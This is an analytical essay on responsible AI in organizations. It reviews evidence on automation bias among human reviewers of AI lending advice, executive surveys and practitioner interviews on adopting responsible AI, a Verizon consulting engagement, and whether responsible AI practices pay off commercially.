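In the experiment closest to the invented bank, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Yet the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported of the same study that they largely ignored the advice. They failed to tell good advice from bad, rather than obeying it blindly, and a reviewer who often overrules the system at the wrong moments does little to protect applicants. Similarly, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

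*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to be quick. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and when such experts did show bias, it was much weaker. Loan officers are experts too, so the bank's reviewers may do better than most experiments suggest. But the participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study were also professionals, and they did not prevent the discrimination.

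How well reviewers catch the system's mistakes depends partly on how the bank organizes their work. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. If overturning a refusal requires a memo and confirming it takes one click, the bank's reviewers will confirm too many, so both should require the same paperwork. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research finding that reviewers rely less on a machine if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Adding an explanation can make them rely on it more, unless the explanation makes the answer easy to check. It is less clear whether giving them more than 15 minutes would help, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive.

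The bank needs the appeal as well as the review, because a careful reviewer who never hears about the parental leave will confirm the refusal in good faith. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the person who operates the system, when it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

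Baeza-Yates's preference for humans "in charge" does not by itself answer the critics, since a person can be formally in charge and still approve whatever the machine recommends. He would need evidence that reviewers overturn wrong refusals more often than right ones. A bank could collect it by taking 100 old applications from borrowers who repaid and 100 from borrowers who defaulted, marking them all as refusals and mixing them into the reviewers' queue. The review would improve decisions if reviewers overturned 70 of the first group and 20 of the second, but would be worthless if they overturned 40 of each. The results would also be useful in court, because *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred. If the results were bad, the executives would have to redesign the review or switch the system off, because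 a loan officer has no power to do either.

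## Surveys, interviews and a client case: can organizations do it?

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of "Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate", but readers may still disagree with it, since a six-page magazine article seldom gets a formal reply. A good deal of research bears on its two claims about organizations: that many do not know how to practise responsible AI, and that those that practise it gain from it.

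Baeza-Yates made a stronger version of the first claim in the abstract of his 2024 PyCon DE talk, where he wrote that most companies do not know how to implement all of the principles, governance and regulation that responsible AI covers. The word "all" makes this easier to prove, because a bank that tests carefully for bias but does not know how to run an appeals procedure would count as one of these companies.

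### What practitioners told researchers

The best evidence on this claim is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues. It covers peer-reviewed studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in companies. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new ones. They ended up with 161 papers, published between 2019 and August 2025, and read them all without help from generative AI.

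Practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. In earlier studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In studies since 2023, more developers describe routine bias tests, and good documentation has become a performance target for some employees.

However, in more than 120 of the 161 papers, even people whose job included responsible AI often lacked the training to do it well. Some who wanted to use fairness software confused two of its measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. For a bank, the first compares approval rates between groups (like the invented bank's ratio of 0.70), and the second compares them only among people who would repay. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which does little if other columns, such as occupation, indicate a person's sex. Some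 ran every measure in the toolkit and then picked a few to justify their model.

All this supports Baeza-Yates and Fayyad. But more than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and launching products, so at least 81 must report both problems. Practitioners described understaffed teams, deadlines set by product managers, and executives who resisted checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups had even less time for responsible AI than large companies.

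These figures count papers, not companies. Most of the papers rely on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two include a controlled experiment. People who work on responsible AI, like the staff of almost any department, also have a reason to say that their work needs more money.

The review also underrepresents some of the article's intended readers. Deng and colleagues left out papers that dealt only with public-sector developers, so their findings may not apply to a benefits office. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most participants were engineers, designers or specialists in responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues want more research on others, including the procurement staff who decide which systems an organization buys.

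### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover far more companies. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed top executives at 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. They excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and concentrated on those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years. The companies they surveyed were therefore larger by revenue than companies in general, and probably more concerned about AI.

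Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The organizational score averages its answers about matters such as governance, procurement and the monitoring of AI systems. The operational score is the percentage of relevant safeguards that the company has fully put into use. A company that had fully put seven of 20 relevant safeguards into use would score 35, which was about the average. On the organizational score, 9% of companies reached the top level (87.5 or more), compared with 0.8% on the operational score, and no company reached it on both. Many companies had set up committees and policies faster than they had introduced safeguards.

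The operational score is probably too high for some companies. Executives first chose which risks were relevant to them, then answered questions only about safeguards against those risks. A bank that did not select bias as a relevant risk would lose no points for never testing for it. Only 29% of executives chose discrimination and fairness.

The consulting firm Accenture, whose staff worked on the 2024 survey with Stanford researchers, repeated the exercise with Stanford in 2025, this time with 1,500 companies. World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) compares the two years on a simpler scale with four stages:

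| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Efforts are ad hoc | 8% | 14% |
| 2. There is a strategy, but little practice | 78% | 67% |
| 3. Many measures are in use, but the company is weak at anticipating risks | 14% | 19% |
| 4. Responsible AI is fully in operation and anticipates risks | 0% | Under 1% |

The share of companies at the third stage grew, but so did the share at the first. The second sample was 50% larger, so some of the change may come from surveying different companies. Public services did better than any other sector, with 34% at the third stage, although only 70 public service organizations took part.

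The World Economic Forum concludes that most organizations understand why responsible AI matters but that the "how" remains elusive. Baeza-Yates and Fayyad claim almost exactly the same thing. The stages cannot establish this, because a company without an appeals procedure would be in the same stage whether it didn't know how to design one or didn't want to pay for one.

Reuel and colleagues asked about skills more directly. About 20% of companies said they had too few people skilled in areas such as reducing technical risks, AI law or governance, and 32% said the same about human-centred design. Far more companies fell short in practice, so either executives overestimate what their staff can do, or something other than a lack of skill holds most companies back.

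There is some evidence that executives overestimate how mature their responsible AI programmes are. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 55% of respondents did so, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. A later BCG survey of 1,221 respondents, completed in 2025, found that 85% were implementing responsible AI and 25% had fully mature frameworks. In the same year, Accenture and Stanford put under 1% of companies at their top stage of maturity. The gap between 25% and under 1% must come mostly from how each survey defines maturity, so neither percentage is much use without its definition.

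Studying public documents avoids relying on companies' assessments of themselves, but it misses what they do without announcing it. Researchers examined the disclosures of 2,972 companies and found that only 13% aligned their strategy with a formal AI framework, according to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*. Few companies showed that they conducted adequate ethical impact assessments.

In the 2024 survey, 88% of companies thought that the developers of generative AI models, rather than the organizations using them, were responsible for reducing the risks. Baeza-Yates and Matthews hold instead that an organization is responsible for the system it deploys. Executives who think the responsibility belongs to OpenAI or Google have little reason to learn how to reduce the risks themselves.

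### Missing knowledge or missing power?

Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, tried to explain why published principles have so little effect. They searched two academic databases and Google for "responsible AI" with words such as "problems" and "gaps", and found 466 results. From the relevant ones they collected 13 limitations and kept five that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources.

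The first obstacle is that principles such as "fairness" are too abstract for a developer to act on. The second is that they reflect a narrow set of values and can conflict with one another or with a company's business goals. There are also few ways to measure whether a company has met them, and the work of building a system is split among many people. Finally, companies often have no employee who argues for the principles and is accountable for them. Because this list came from a search for problems, it can't be used to estimate how often principles work.

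Training could help with the abstract principles and perhaps with measurement, but it would do much less about business goals. Sadek and colleagues give the example of Meta, which promises users transparency and control. Real control would let people avoid topics that draw them in against their interests, but Meta earns more when they stay longer. Meta instead offers users a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". Training would do little to change this, because Meta's engineers surely know how to build a better control already.

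Sadek and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which tested whether guidelines change behaviour. Software engineers and students made decisions in eleven ethical scenarios, and reading the ACM's code of ethics had virtually no effect on their choices. This gives reason to doubt that distributing principles will be enough, although the code is older and more general than the ACM principles that Baeza-Yates helped write, and reading a text is not the same as taking a course.

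In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), a paper from a conference on AI, ethics and society, Ruster argues that companies have faced a similar challenge before. In the 1990s, Weaver and colleagues studied the largest American firms and found that most had adopted ethics codes, which was easy to do, but that they differed widely in how far they acted on them. A code can remain symbolic because a company can publish it without changing who makes decisions or what it rewards, while acting on it might mean cancelling a product.

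Ruster identifies four barriers in research on AI: developers think of technology as neutral, they lack the power to act, the work is so divided that preventing harm always seems to be somebody else's job, and the company's culture does not support ethical concerns. The second barrier most weakens the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. Ruster cites a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist, so a course on spotting such problems would have taught them what they already knew. Many did nothing about the problems because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed to stay for a visa.

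Interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives point to both kinds of obstacle. One practitioner in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." A data scientist at a financial institution had free fairness software but didn't use it because there was no guidance on when or how to do so. The article concludes that the main barrier is turning principles into practice with limited resources, rather than a lack of awareness or commitment. But several of its remedies change people's jobs and rewards. For example, a Nordic energy company began to consider data scientists' engagement with fairness audits in their performance reviews.

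The data scientist lacked knowledge that a short course might have supplied, and the employer could have provided that course but had not. Missing knowledge often results from missing incentives, especially at large companies. A company with $500 million in revenue can hire an expert or train its staff. If it still does not know how to test a lending system several years after buying one, it has probably decided to spend the money on something else. Ignorance is a better explanation when a small charity has just bought its first chatbot.

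Baeza-Yates and Fayyad are right that many organizations do not know how to practise responsible AI, but this lack of knowledge explains less than they suggest. Their recommendations are better than their diagnosis, because the road map is supposed to lead to a governance structure as well as courses. If that structure gives somebody the power to stop a launch, it deals with the engineers' problem directly. But the executives whose launches it would delay have to grant that power, and an adviser can only recommend it.

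Deng and colleagues make similar recommendations. They want companies to train people in each role regularly, build the checks into existing product reviews, and name people who are responsible for the results and have the staff and authority to act. They also report that practitioners often persuade executives to pay for this work by pointing to regulation, even before it takes effect, or to customers who ask for explanations of a system's decisions. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems therefore weakens one of the best arguments staff have.

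Deng and colleagues also warn regulators about symbolic compliance, in which a company creates the required documents and committees but makes the same decisions as before. They would rather have companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a rule, the invented bank would have to explain what it changed after finding the ratio of 0.70, not just report the ratio.

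### The Verizon engagement

Verizon, a large American telephone company, asked the institute for help in implementing AI responsibly, Baeza-Yates told Northeastern Global News, and the institute created a method for monitoring fairness as part of the company's framework for assessing risk. He added that the method's effect depends on the people who use it and the support they get, asking, "What are their roles? What skills do they need?"

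Verizon has described its side in more general terms. Michael Raj, a Verizon vice president overseeing AI, said that data scientists have to register their models with a central team for a security review, according to VentureBeat's *Verizon exec reveals responsible AI strategy amid Wild West landscape*. The company's responsible AI unit was growing and served as a single point of contact for safety questions. Verizon had also published its plans in a white paper with Northeastern. Verizon's *Responsible AI Program* (2024) lists the company's principles and mentions a dedicated team, but gives no results and does not name Northeastern.

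These accounts make it credible that a very large company can set up a programme of this kind and that the institute can supply part of it. They do not show whether Verizon's systems became fairer. To judge that, we would need to know how many models the new method flagged, what Verizon changed in them, and whether the gaps between groups of customers then shrank. Baeza-Yates's remark about people and support suggests that he would not treat the method alone as proof.

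A supplier also chooses which clients to talk about. Northeastern University promotes the engagement on a web page, *Verizon Communications*, where visitors can request the case study by leaving their contact details. Less successful projects are unlikely to get such a page, and clients may not want them discussed. In 2022 Baeza-Yates told Zicari that he could not give details of his projects with companies because they were confidential.

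Verizon is also an unusually favourable case because it asked for help. It already had some motivation and needed expertise, which is the situation the article describes. A company whose executives see no reason to ask for help would be a harder test.

### Does responsible AI pay?

The evidence that companies gain from responsible AI consists mostly of executives' opinions. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 49.3% of respondents saw it as a way to increase revenue and 43% as a way to improve their reputation, while only 13.4% said it was slowing innovation. PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders what they thought were the biggest benefits organizations could gain from it. These answers don't measure changes in revenue, and executives may not have told the surveyors what they really believe.

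The most impressive figures, which Newsbytes.PH reported from Accenture's 2024 survey, have the same weakness. Executives estimated that fully mature practices would raise their AI-related revenue by an average of 18%, and that one major AI incident would wipe out 24% of their company's market value. But no company in the survey had reached full maturity, so the 18% is a guess rather than a reported result.

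The guess about incidents matters even more to the commercial argument. Suppose a company worth $10 billion spends $12 million a year on responsible AI. If a major incident would cost it 24% of its value, or $2.4 billion, the programme breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of an incident by half a percentage point. If an incident would cost 1%, or $100 million, the programme would have to lower that chance by 12 percentage points. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a typical company, and the incident trackers can't be used to estimate the chance of an incident.

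Even a real correlation between responsible practices and profit would not show that the practices increase profit. Well-managed companies may be better both at overseeing AI and at making money from it, and profitable companies can more easily afford an ethics team. To measure the effect, a company with 40 product teams could introduce a new review in 20 of them, chosen at random, and in the other 20 a year later. It could then compare the two groups' costs, delays, complaints and sales during that year. No published study seems to isolate the effect of responsible AI on efficiency, reputation or legal costs.

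Practitioners told researchers that they often rely on the commercial argument to persuade their managers, and Deng and colleagues found several papers that recommend it. Other researchers warn that companies persuaded this way may adopt only the measures that suit their business. A bank worried about its reputation, for example, might publish a set of principles without giving the applicants it refuses anyone to contact.
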